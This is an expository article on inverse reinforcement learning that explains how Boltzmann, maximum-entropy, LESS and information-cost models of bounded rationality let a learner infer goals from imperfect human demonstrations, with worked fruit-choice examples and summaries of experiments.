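# Bounded rationality models of imperfect human demonstrators

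## The problem of inferring goals from imperfect behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring a demonstrator's goals from its behaviour. The demonstrator is a person or animal, and the learner that makes the inference is usually a computer program. Demonstrators forget things, run short of time and sometimes reach for the wrong item, so their behaviour is only a rough guide to their goals. The learner therefore has to assume something about how goals produce actions, including mistakes. One source of such assumptions is bounded rationality, the idea that people pursue their goals as well as limited time, information and computation allow.

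In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores outcomes, and a program finds by trial and error the behaviour that scores well. In 1998 the computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem, known as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind* (Ruiz-Serra and Harré, 2023) gives his definition of the task as determining the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and, where needed, its sensory inputs and a model of its environment. Control engineers had been studying essentially the same problem since the 1960s. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists arrived at it independently, under the name of dynamic discrete choice. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement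 learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) introduced the first IRL algorithms, which assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, though that of real demonstrators rarely is.

### States, actions and rewards

Nina, an office worker, fetches a piece of fruit from the kitchen every afternoon. A state describes her situation at one moment, such as standing in front of a bowl that holds an apple and an orange. An action is something she can do in that state, such as taking the apple. Her policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Her reward function assigns each state or outcome a number that measures how much she wants it. In one-off choices, economists call that number utility.

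The value of an action, or Q-value, is its immediate reward plus the discounted future rewards an agent can expect if it acts as well as possible from then on. Suppose eating an orange is worth 4 to Nina and eating an apple is worth 3, but she has a meeting straight afterwards, and sitting through it with sticky hands from the orange is worth −2. Suppose also that she discounts the future, so that a reward one step away counts for nine tenths of the same reward now. Eating the apple then has a Q-value of 3, and eating the orange has a Q-value of 4 − 0.9 × 2 = 2.2, so Nina should take the apple even though she prefers the taste of oranges.

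The Q-value depends on what Nina expects to happen as well as on what she likes. Ruiz-Serra and Harré make the same distinction when they compare IRL with how people infer one another's mental states: the reward function corresponds to desires, and the demonstrator's picture of how actions lead to outcomes corresponds to beliefs. If Nina wrongly thinks that the meeting is off, she will take the orange, and a learner who does not know about her error will misjudge what she wants.

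### Copying behaviour and inferring the goal behind it

A learner often needs to behave well rather than to know the demonstrator's goals, and the demonstrations already provide examples of good behaviour. Behaviour cloning uses these examples to fit a policy directly to pairs of states and actions, without inferring a reward function. It is simple, works well in many settings, and can be used without assuming that the demonstrator's actions are any good.

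Copying an expert's actions fails when circumstances change. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly after watching an expert driver. A robot that copies turns has no turn to copy at an intersection the expert never visited, but one that has inferred the expert's goals, such as higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, can plan a route through streets neither has seen. Small copying errors also compound, because each one takes the robot further from the situations in its training data. The best policy for the expert may also be a poor one for a robot with a different body.

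Economists also infer goals to predict responses to policies nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax has varied too little for historical data to show the effect of cutting it. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated Danish car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax, then computed how the same owners would behave under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars together with a higher tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off while raising revenue and cutting emissions. Whether citizens would be better off depends on their preferences, so a summary of past purchases could not have supported that claim. IRL has also worked at scale. Rawat and Rust report that researchers fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google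 Maps trips, and that its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

Imperfect demonstrations give another reason to infer a person's goals rather than copy their behaviour. Suppose that over ten afternoons Nina takes an apple eight times and an orange twice, and that both oranges were mistakes. A colleague who fetches her fruit by copying these frequencies will bring the wrong one about two days in ten, while one who has worked out that she prefers apples will bring an apple every time. The second colleague does better than Nina did, but only because he correctly identified which of her choices were mistakes.

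### Why every inference needs a behaviour model

That decision has to come from somewhere. Bayes' rule shows where:

P(reward | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward) × P(reward)

The last term is the prior, the probability the learner gives to each candidate reward function before seeing any demonstrations. The term on the left is the posterior, the probability it should give to each candidate afterwards. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the learner multiplies the two terms on the right for every candidate and rescales the results to sum to one. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduced this way of combining prior knowledge with an expert's actions. The method produces a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single best guess.

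The middle term, P(behaviour | reward), is the likelihood, the probability that the demonstrator would have acted as she did if she had that reward function. Neither the data nor the prior supplies this probability, so the learner has to assume a behaviour model, which gives the probability of each action given the demonstrator's reward function, beliefs and limits. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) list this model among the learner's starting inputs, alongside the prior and a description of the environment. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a uniform prior, which treats all candidates alike, so the posterior is the likelihood rescaled, and how the learner interprets the behaviour depends almost entirely on the behaviour model.

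Methods that do not use Bayesian inference also rely on a model of the expert's behaviour. Several early algorithms search for a reward function under which the expert's policy scores at least as well as every alternative, which assumes that the expert never errs.

### Eight apples and two oranges

Nina's ten afternoons illustrate the problems that assumption causes. If we ignore the meeting and treat each afternoon as a one-off choice, there are three hypotheses to consider: she prefers apples, she prefers oranges, or she is indifferent and picks at random.

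Suppose a woman chooses an apple eight times and an orange twice, and a learner assumes she is perfectly rational. If she preferred apples, she would never take an orange, so the likelihood of the whole record would be zero. It would also be zero if she preferred oranges, because she would never take an apple. If she were indifferent, the likelihood would be one half to the tenth power, or about 0.001, so indifference receives all of the posterior probability. The learner concludes that a woman who chose apples four times as often as oranges does not care which she gets. If its prior had excluded indifference, it could not reach any conclusion, because every product of prior and likelihood in Bayes' rule would be zero.

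A behaviour model can include slips, in which a person takes the fruit she likes less with some fixed probability. At a slip rate of 20 percent, a preference for apples gives a record of eight apples and two oranges a likelihood of 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.0067. A preference for oranges gives it a likelihood of 0.2⁸ × 0.8², which is 4,096 times smaller. With equal priors, the posterior depends on the assumed slip rate.

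| Assumed slip rate | Prefers apples | Indifferent | Prefers oranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 2% | 26% | 74% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 82% | 18% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 87% | 13% | under 0.1% |

The data are the same in every row. A learner who thinks Nina slips once in fifty choices considers two slips in ten unlikely, and so leans towards thinking she is indifferent. A learner who expects one slip in ten is fairly sure that she likes apples.

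Rawat and Rust call the problem in the first row "statistical degeneracy". An optimal policy generally picks one action in each state, while real people do different things in what looks like the same state. Economists usually explain this by assuming that the observer sees only part of the state, rather than that people make mistakes. For example, Nina's meeting may have been cancelled on two of the ten days. If she knew this and the learner did not, the orange could have been the right choice on both days, and her policy would have looked random to the learner despite being optimal throughout. So variation in behaviour does not, on its own, show that anyone made a mistake. The standard economic version of this explanation yields the same formula as the Boltzmann rule, the most common model of noisy choice, in which mistakes become rarer as the gap in value between the options grows.

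### Bounded rationality

A slip rate describes mistakes without explaining them. Most later models draw on an explanation that goes back to the economist Herbert Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, which examines what the standard theory requires of a person. She must attach a definite pay-off to every possible outcome and rank all the pay-offs consistently. As Simon put it, "The classical theory does not tolerate the incomparability of oranges and apples." She must also know which outcomes each action can lead to, usually with their probabilities. Simon saw no evidence that people can or do perform these computations in situations of any complexity.

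Simon argued that the definition of rational choice can count the mind's computational limits among the constraints of the problem. A runner's top speed is a similar constraint, and she isn't irrational for failing to exceed it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" in 1957, and it now covers a wide range of theories that depart from perfect rationality.

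One of Simon's examples is a man selling a house who regards any price above $15,000 as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. He would surely prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but Simon points out that offers may come one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse each before he sees the next. Taking the first satisfactory offer then makes sense and spares him a great deal of calculation. A rule of this kind can also greatly reduce the search in chess. Simon estimated that eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, but by searching only for clearly won positions, he needed fewer than 100 lines of play in the two positions he tried.

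This changes what a learner can infer from an action. The seller who accepts $16,000 may simply have stopped looking for a better offer, so his acceptance does not show that he is indifferent to another $9,000.

### Random slips and systematic errors

Boundedly rational people make both random slips and systematic errors, and the difference matters a great deal for inference. Random slips follow no pattern and are equally likely on every occasion. If Nina prefers apples and chooses oranges only through random slips, observing her on more afternoons will make her preference clearer. False beliefs, strong temptations and habits all produce systematic errors, which repeatedly push behaviour in the same direction.

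Suppose Nina actually prefers oranges. The apples sit at the front of the bowl, and on the eight days in ten when she is in a hurry, she takes whatever is nearest. Her record will look the same as before. But a learner who assumes random slips at 20 percent will favour a preference for apples by 4,096 to 1 after ten afternoons, and by about 10³⁶ to 1 after a hundred afternoons in the same proportions, so more data makes this learner more certain of something false. A better statistician would get no further with the same record, because "likes apples and slips" and "likes oranges and hurries" give every sequence of choices the same probability.

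*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) argues against treating all error as noise, because someone who keeps missing her preferred option due to a bias will look like someone who does not want it. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in simulation that a learner who treats a systematically irrational person as merely noisy can do worse than one who ignores the behaviour and keeps to its prior. Demonstrators may also change over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on imperfect humans assumed their policies were fixed. If both of Nina's oranges came in the first two days, she may just have been finding out what she liked.

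### A price on information and a process in time

What a learner needs, then, is a behaviour model in which the errors have causes. Two families of models try to supply one.

The first penalises deliberation. The statistician Leonard Savage saw the need for this in the 1960s, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. Under the standard theory, taken literally, a person who must bet on a remote digit of pi should compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, and suspected that the attempt would end in paradox. The information-theoretic models try to allow for it by starting from a default policy, which is how the demonstrator would act without deliberating, and penalising every departure from it.

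The usual measure of that departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the sum, over all options, of the new probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Staying at 50/50 gives 0, while moving from 50/50 to 90/10 gives 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

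If Nina's default is to grab either fruit with equal probability, her 80/20 record diverges from that default by about 0.19 nats. Never taking an orange would have required a divergence of 0.69 nats. On this account, she took the two oranges because further thought would have taken more effort than it was worth.

The second family treats a decision as something that takes time. In the drift-diffusion model (DDM), noisy evidence about the options accumulates until it reaches one of two boundaries, which determines the choice. Errors happen when noise carries the evidence to the wrong boundary. Because the model also predicts how long a choice takes, the learner can use decision times as well as choices. Suppose two people each take the apple eight times in ten, but one decides quickly and the other slowly. Their choices look identical, but the learner can use their decision times to infer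 that the quicker person has stronger evidence and requires less of it before choosing.

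## The Boltzmann model of noisy choice

Most research on imperfect demonstrators uses a simpler model than either of these, called Boltzmann rationality. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled value:

P(a) = exp(β V(a)) / Σ exp(β V(b))

Here V(a) is the value of option a, meaning its utility in a one-off choice or its Q-value in a sequence of choices, and the sum runs over every option b. The scale β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and as β grows, nearly all the probability goes to the best one. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes this as the model researchers most often use for human feedback. The model's main attraction is that it makes large mistakes less likely than small ones. With a fixed slip rate, Nina would be as likely to pick a rotten orange over a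 good apple as to confuse two fruits she likes almost equally.

With two options, the odds of choosing the first are exp(β × the difference in value). Nina took eight apples and two oranges, so her odds of choosing an apple were 4 to 1, and the best-fitting value of β times the difference is ln 4, or about 1.39. With the same β, she would take the apple 67 percent of the time if the difference were half as large and 94 percent of the time if it were twice as large.

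Her choices determine only the product of β and the difference in Q-values. The Q-values worked out earlier, 3 for the apple and 2.2 for the orange, differ by 0.8, which makes β about 1.73. A woman who cared ten times as much about the difference but had a β of 0.17 would leave the same record of choices, so a learner cannot tell a weak preference followed carefully from a strong one followed carelessly. Adding the same amount to both Q-values also leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states in a review of the statistics that only differences in reward are identifiable from pairwise data.

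A quantity of known value can separate the two factors. Suppose someone attaches a dollar to the orange, and Nina then takes each fruit half the time. If she values money at its face value, the difference between the fruits is worth a dollar to her, and β is 1.39 per dollar. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) applies this idea by estimating β times the preference from ordinary comparisons, then β from comparisons between options with different payments.

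### Where the rule comes from

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a model for ranking items from paired comparisons. Each item has a positive strength, and the probability that it wins a comparison is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength is the exponential of a reward, the model is the Boltzmann rule for two options. Developers of language models now use the Bradley-Terry model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to learn rewards from people's choices between two responses.

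The psychologist Duncan Luce extended the idea to larger sets in 1959. His choice axiom implies that the ratio between the probabilities of two options does not depend on what else is available. If Nina takes apples four times as often as oranges, she still does so after someone adds bananas to the bowl. Each option can therefore be assigned a positive number, with the probability of choosing it proportional to that number. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces the model used in robotics to this axiom. In that model, the options are whole trajectories, and each trajectory's number is the exponential of its reward.

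Economists reached the same formula through the random utility models that Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s. In these models, each option's utility is its value plus a random term, and the person always chooses the option with the highest utility. If the random terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a long upper tail, the choice probabilities obey the Boltzmann rule. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) notes that with two options, the difference between the two random terms follows a logistic distribution, so the choice probability is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability for the difference in value. The rationality parameter is then one divided by the scale of the noise.

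McFadden's random term can stand for anything the economist does not observe, such as Nina's cancelled meeting. The name "Boltzmann" comes from the Boltzmann distribution in physics, which gives the probability of a system's states from their energies, with β as the inverse of temperature. The rule also follows from a penalty on information and from the accumulation of noisy evidence.

### The rule inside Bayesian inference

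Ramachandran and Amir used the Boltzmann rule as the likelihood in Bayes' theorem. In their model, the probability that an expert takes action a in state s is proportional to exp(αQ\*(s, a)), where Q\* is the ordinary Q-value and α, their name for β, represents the learner's confidence in the expert. They assume that the expert's policy doesn't change, so the likelihood of a record is the product of the likelihoods of its actions. The resulting posterior has no simple formula, so their program takes small random steps through the space of reward functions, visiting each one roughly in proportion to its posterior probability.

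They tested the method on randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states. One demonstrator was a program that had stopped learning before it reached the optimal policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The estimated rewards were closer to the true ones than those from Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm, and the policies computed from them lost less value. Neither demonstrator followed the Boltzmann rule, so the rule was somewhat useful even as an approximation.

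A Boltzmann model that uses Q\* describes a person who may make a mistake now but evaluates every action as though she will never make another. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this from a self-consistent version, in which the values allow for the demonstrator's own later errors. On an icy cliff path, a walker described by the first version has no reason to avoid the edge, because she expects to place every later step perfectly, while one described by the second stays well back. A learner that applies the first version to a cautious walker may wrongly attribute her distance from the edge to a dislike of the view.

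The psychologists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum used the same kind of inference, which they called inverse planning, to explain how people read one another's goals. In their experiments, people watched a simple animated figure move through a maze and judged where it was heading. In their model, observers treat the figure as an approximately rational planner and use Bayes' rule to work back from its path to its goal. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues list this among several projects that adopted the Boltzmann rule at around the same time for different reasons.

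### Scoring whole trajectories

In another of those projects, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues wanted to learn what taxi drivers look for in a route. They described each route by features, such as its miles of interstate and its number of left turns, and assumed that its reward was a weighted sum of these. They looked for a probability distribution over routes whose average features matched those of the routes the drivers had taken. Many distributions meet this condition, so they chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread, because any other would favour some routes for reasons the data do not support. Under this distribution, a route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, with β absorbed into the weights.

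To find the weights, the learner compares the features it predicts with those it observes. If the drivers use more interstate than predicted, it raises the weight on interstate. It stops adjusting the weights when the predicted and observed features match.

The data came from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles in twelve weeks on a network of over 300,000 road segments. Ziebart and colleagues trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. On average, the predicted route matched 78.8 percent of the distance driven. A model that applied the Boltzmann rule at each junction, as Ramachandran and Amir did, matched 77.3 percent, and one that assumed drivers take the fastest route matched 72.4 percent. The improvement over the junction-by-junction model was small but statistically significant.

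The two ways of applying the rule can disagree even when all routes are equally good. Suppose a driver leaving A can turn left onto a road that runs straight to B, or right onto one that later forks into two routes to B. The rule for whole trajectories gives each of the three routes a probability of one third. The rule for single actions compares only the two turns at the first junction. Both lead to equally good routes, so each gets one half, and the fork then splits the right turn's half into two quarters. Ziebart and colleagues object that the single-action rule gives routes of equal reward different probabilities merely because of where the roads branch. Under this rule, the best route may not be the most probable.

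### Why random outcomes need a causal version

When outcomes depend partly on chance, a person cannot choose a whole trajectory. The 2008 method therefore used an approximation in which an action's probability is proportional to the average of the exponentiated rewards that may follow it. Suppose a driver can take a road with a guaranteed reward of 2 or one that gives 0 or 4 with equal probability. Both roads have an expected reward of 2. But exp(2) is 7.4, while the average of exp(0) and exp(4) is 27.8, so the approximation predicts that she will gamble 79 percent of the time. If she is indifferent and gambles half the time, the learner will have to attribute her apparent reluctance to gamble to something else.

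Brian Ziebart's later method, maximum causal entropy IRL, avoids the problem. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) splits the entropy of a trajectory into two parts, one from the randomness of the world and the other from the randomness of the person's actions given what has happened so far. She controls only her actions. Maximising the sum would therefore favour policies that seek out unpredictable places, an effect that *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) attributes to "bonus entropy" from the environment. The causal version maximises only the part that comes from her actions, which leads back to a rule for single actions with a different kind of value:

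P(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × the expected V of the next state

V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, b))

In Nina's example, the discount factor γ is 0.9. Researchers call these values "soft" because V is a smoothed version of the maximum. Without discounting, both roads in the gambling example have a Q of 2, and the driver takes each half the time. In the fork example, the two routes beyond the fork add ln 2 to the value of turning right. She turns right with odds of 2 to 1, so all three routes again have a probability of one third. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the causal and original models are identical whenever the outcomes of actions are certain.

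### The same rule in games

In a game, the value of an action depends on what the other players do, and they may be making mistakes too. In Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey's quantal response equilibrium (1995), each player's choice probabilities are a Boltzmann response to expected pay-offs, which depend on the other players' probabilities. As β grows, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match and the second wins if they differ. Each win is worth 1, except that a match on heads is worth 9 to the first player. In the Nash equilibrium, the first player chooses heads half the time, because any other frequency would give the second player a pattern to exploit. In the quantal response equilibrium with β = 1, the first player chooses heads about 89 percent of the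 time. A learner that assumed Nash play would fit this behaviour poorly.

### Duplicate options

Luce's axiom has a well-known weakness, which the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1960. Suppose a commuter likes driving and taking the bus equally, so she takes the bus half the time. The bus company then adds a second bus on the same route at the same times, identical except for its colour. All three options have equal value, so under the axiom each has a probability of one third, and her chance of taking a bus rises from 1/2 to 2/3, even though the second bus gives her no reason to drive less.

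The problem is more serious for movement than for buses because a robot arm or a pedestrian can follow infinitely many paths, most of which have near-duplicates. Giving each of the three routes from A to B a probability of one third is sensible if they are all different, but not if the two beyond the fork run along opposite sides of the same street.

The LESS model of Bobu and colleagues divides each trajectory's exponentiated reward by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

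p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / ∫ s(ξ, ξ′) dξ′

Here ξ and ξ′ are trajectories, and s is the similarity between them, which falls along a bell curve as their features diverge. In the commuter's case, the car is similar only to itself, so its weight stays at 1. Each bus is similar to both itself and the other bus, so its weight falls to 1/2, and her total chance of taking a bus stays at one half.

They tested this with 77 online participants, who chose a path around an obstacle on a grid. One group had two equally short paths, one to the left and one to the right, and 47.5 percent went left. The other group had the same two paths plus two more that resembled the right-hand one. The Boltzmann rule predicted that the share going left would fall to 23 percent, while LESS predicted no change. The actual share was 41 percent, which differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction.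 The second group had only 37 people, too few to rule out a modest effect of the extra paths.

Crowding also affects what a learner infers. A Boltzmann learner infers too little from a demonstration with many close alternatives, because it gives that demonstration a low probability under every reward function that favours it, and too much from a demonstration with few. In simulations, each model recovered the true reward better when the demonstrators followed that model, so LESS is the better choice only if people do group similar options.

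Results with real demonstrations were mixed. Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a coffee mug. Researchers can compare each demonstration only with a sample of the possible trajectories, and the inferred reward may depend on the sample. In a task that involved keeping the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent answers than the Boltzmann rule from a single demonstration when the sample held 100 trajectories or fewer. When the learner pooled all twelve demonstrations, the Boltzmann rule was more consistent. LESS also depends on someone choosing features that capture what people regard as similar.

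### Estimating the rationality parameter

Many researchers set β to 1, which measures rewards in units of the demonstrator's noise. This does little harm when the data come from one person and one kind of behaviour. It matters more when the data come from several sources, because a single β gives a careless demonstration as much weight as a careful answer.

Ghosal and colleagues estimated a separate β for each type of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories, and "e-stops", in which a person halts a robot partway through its path. They first calibrated β by having people pursue a reward function that the researchers had given them. Because the reward was known, they could estimate β from people's choices. In simulated grid worlds, they used four calibration rewards with five pieces of feedback each, then inferred an unknown reward from five more. When the simulated person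 was very noisy, using the fitted β gave much better results than β = 1, and nearly matched using the true β.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. If a person always chooses the best option, her true reward function remains one of the best explanations of her choices at any β. But a single mistake counts heavily against it when β is high. If Nina values an apple 1 more than an orange and takes an orange, her true preference gives that choice a probability of 27 percent at β = 1 but less than 1 percent at β = 5. A learner that assumes a high β will therefore move quickly to the wrong reward function after a mistake. Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on the low side.

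The value of β also determines which kind of feedback is most informative. A demonstration is a choice among all possible trajectories, so it reveals a lot when the person is nearly rational. When she is noisy, her trajectory will probably reveal little, and a well-chosen comparison is more useful. Seven people tried the system, giving demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from their demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which they answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request. Fitting β also helped with some simulated biases, but not with excessive optimism, a systematic error that no value of β reproduced well.

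People also differ from one another. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimated a β for each of 4,091 online workers who had judged which of two faces was older. A worker who guesses at random has a β of zero, and one who deliberately answers wrongly has a negative β. Their model ordered 79.21 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 79.01 percent for the plain Bradley-Terry model. The small gain is unsurprising because the data set's creators had already removed workers who failed easy test questions. When the researchers added simulated spammers, up to 44 percent of the workforce, the plain model became substantially less accurate, while theirs held up much better.

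A person may also choose consistently but pursue slightly the wrong goal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) models each demonstrator with a β and a personal bias added to a reward function that all of them share. The learner estimates the shared reward, the βs and the biases together, and demonstrators with a high β have more influence on the shared reward. In grid worlds with five simulated demonstrators, the resulting policies scored 30.3 percent better on average than those from ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. On two Atari games, with demonstrations from a mixture of expert programs and human players, they scored 17 percent better than a leading IRL method and 41 percent better than an earlier method that estimated expertise without the bias.

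Better scores do not show that the learner has found the right reward. The likelihood does not prevent it from setting the shared reward to zero and attributing everything to personal biases, so the method adds a penalty for large biases. The penalty does not guarantee that the learner recovers the true reward, and a bias common to all the demonstrators would still look like part of that reward.

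The rationality parameter might also vary between situations. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces β with a function of the state, so that a driver could be reliable on open roads and erratic at roundabouts. This makes the identifiability problem worse when there is only one demonstrator, because low rewards and low rationality at roundabouts look alike. Lerner therefore assumes that several people share a goal but have different weaknesses. The method recovered known parameters in a toy example, but Lerner did not run the planned experiments, so the idea is otherwise untested.

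In RLHF, some researchers now let β vary with each comparison. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) treats β as a measure of the annotator's attention and notes that when β = 0, a label carries no information about the difference in reward. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) gives every feature its own β in each question, so that a robot can account for people paying attention to some differences between two trajectories and ignoring others.

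Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model to estimate how likely an annotator's choice is to reflect a cognitive bias, such as placing too much weight on the first piece of information. They set β closer to zero when bias is more likely. They tested this on a data set covering 29 biases, with simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. A language model trained this way gave the correct answer 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 42.4 percent before training. With every fixed β they tried, the figure was about 1.7 percent. A different fixed value could hardly have helped, since it would rescale the rewards without changing which answers ranked higher.

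The improvement came from the judge's ability to recognise biased answers. For the 21 biases it identified with more than 85 percent accuracy, correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points relative to training with a fixed β. Correct answers rose by at most one point for the four biases on which its accuracy was below 55 percent. The labels were simulated, so the experiment does not show how well the method would work on real annotators' errors. Horter and colleagues also acknowledge a risk of paternalism, because the judge can discount a sincerely held preference.

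## Bounded rationality as a cost on information

In the Boltzmann model, a demonstrator with a β of zero is equally likely to pick any option. People who act without thinking rarely do this, and instead take the usual road or the nearest fruit. Information-theoretic models therefore start from the demonstrator's default policy and treat deliberation as a costly move away from it. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) derives this cost from three postulates.

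### Three postulates about cost

They start with a physical analogy. A gas molecule moves freely around a box until a piston confines it to a fraction p of the volume. At constant temperature, the work this takes is proportional to −log p, which is also the information gained about the molecule's position. Turning over a coin and turning a train around can fix the same amount of information, but turning the train takes far more work. Deliberation also narrows a set of possibilities, and the effort per unit of information may likewise differ between people and tasks.

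The postulates concern the cost of moving from one state of knowledge to a narrower one. First, the cost depends only on the probability of the narrower state given the wider one. Second, costs are additive, so reaching a state in two stages costs the same as reaching it in one. Third, less probable states cost more to reach.

Suppose Nina is choosing among 16 equally likely restaurants, and narrows them down to four and then to one. Each stage keeps a quarter of the options, so the two stages cost the same. Going straight from 16 to one has a probability of 1/16, and must cost the same as both stages together. In general, the cost function f has to satisfy

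f(pq) = f(p) + f(q)

Ortega, Braun and colleagues point out in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) that only a logarithm turns multiplication into addition in this way while rising steadily as p falls. The cost is therefore −(1/β) log p, where β is a positive number that the postulates don't determine. A higher β means a lower cost for the same p.

The result depends mostly on the second postulate, additivity, which is open to question. Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, prove that every additive cost of this kind is proportional to the KL divergence. Without additivity, many other measures qualify, and under some of them Nina could save effort by splitting her decision into stages. Gottwald and Braun suggest viewing the KL divergence as the part of the cost that no cleverer strategy can remove.

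### The objective and its solution

Deliberation usually shifts the probabilities of the options without settling on one. If p₀ is the default policy and p is the policy after deliberation, the cost attached to option x is (1/β) log(p(x)/p₀(x)). Averaging this over the options, weighted by p, gives the KL divergence divided by β. The demonstrator's objective is expected utility minus this cost:

Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log(p(x)/p₀(x))

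Researchers call this quantity free energy, after the part of a physical system's energy that is available to do work.

The policy that maximises it has a simple formula. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) derives it with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which enforces the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each p(x) to zero gives

U(x) − (1/β)[log(p(x)/p₀(x)) + 1] − λ = 0

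so log(p(x)/p₀(x)) equals βU(x) plus a constant that is the same for every option. Taking exponentials gives

p(x) = p₀(x) exp(βU(x)) / Z

Z = Σ p₀(x) exp(βU(x))

The objective is strictly concave, so this is its only maximum. Corollary 3 in Ortega and Braun's paper mistakenly leaves p₀ out of Z, so the probabilities would not sum to one. Their later summary of the theory has the correct version.

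When the default is uniform, p₀ cancels and the Boltzmann rule remains. A learner who uses the Boltzmann rule therefore in effect assumes that the demonstrator has no habits. Ortega and Braun note that quantal response equilibrium is a special case of their model for the same reason.

A large β still means near-perfect choice, but as β falls to zero, the demonstrator now returns to her default, whatever the options are worth. The formula also allows a negative β, which describes someone who tends towards the worst option.

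Substituting the solution back into the objective gives (1/β) log Z, the certainty equivalent. This is the guaranteed utility the demonstrator would accept in place of the decision, after accounting for the effort of making it. It approaches the utility of the best option as β grows, and the average utility under the default as β approaches zero.

### A habit that hides a preference

In the earlier example, Nina prefers oranges but tends to grab the apples at the front of the bowl. Suppose an orange has a utility of 1 and an apple 0, and that without thinking she would take an orange 20 percent of the time. If β is 2, the weight on the orange is 0.2 × e², or 1.48, and the weight on the apple is 0.8, so she takes the orange 65 percent of the time. With a 50/50 default, she would take it 88 percent of the time.

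An observer who knows nothing of her habit will misread this record. With two options, the formula becomes

log odds = β × the difference in utility + log default odds

For Nina, the scaled preference (β times the difference in utility) is 2 and the habit contributes ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39, for a total of 0.61. An observer who assumes a 50/50 default attributes the whole total to preference, and so infers a scaled preference of 0.61 instead of 2. If the habit were strong enough to outweigh the preference, the observer would infer that Nina prefers the other option.

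| Nina's default (orange/apple) | How often she takes the orange | Scaled preference for oranges inferred from a 50/50 default |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 88% | 2.00 |
| 20/80 | 65% | 0.61 |
| 10/90 | 45% | −0.20 |

In the last row, Nina wants oranges exactly as much as she does in the first and works against her habit to get them, but the observer still concludes that she prefers apples.

Her behaviour makes sense once the effort is included. With the 20/80 default, always taking the orange would have an information cost of ln(5)/2, or 0.80, and leave her with a net 0.20, which she could get by following her habit. Taking the orange 65 percent of the time has a cost of 0.24 and leaves 0.41, which is her certainty equivalent.

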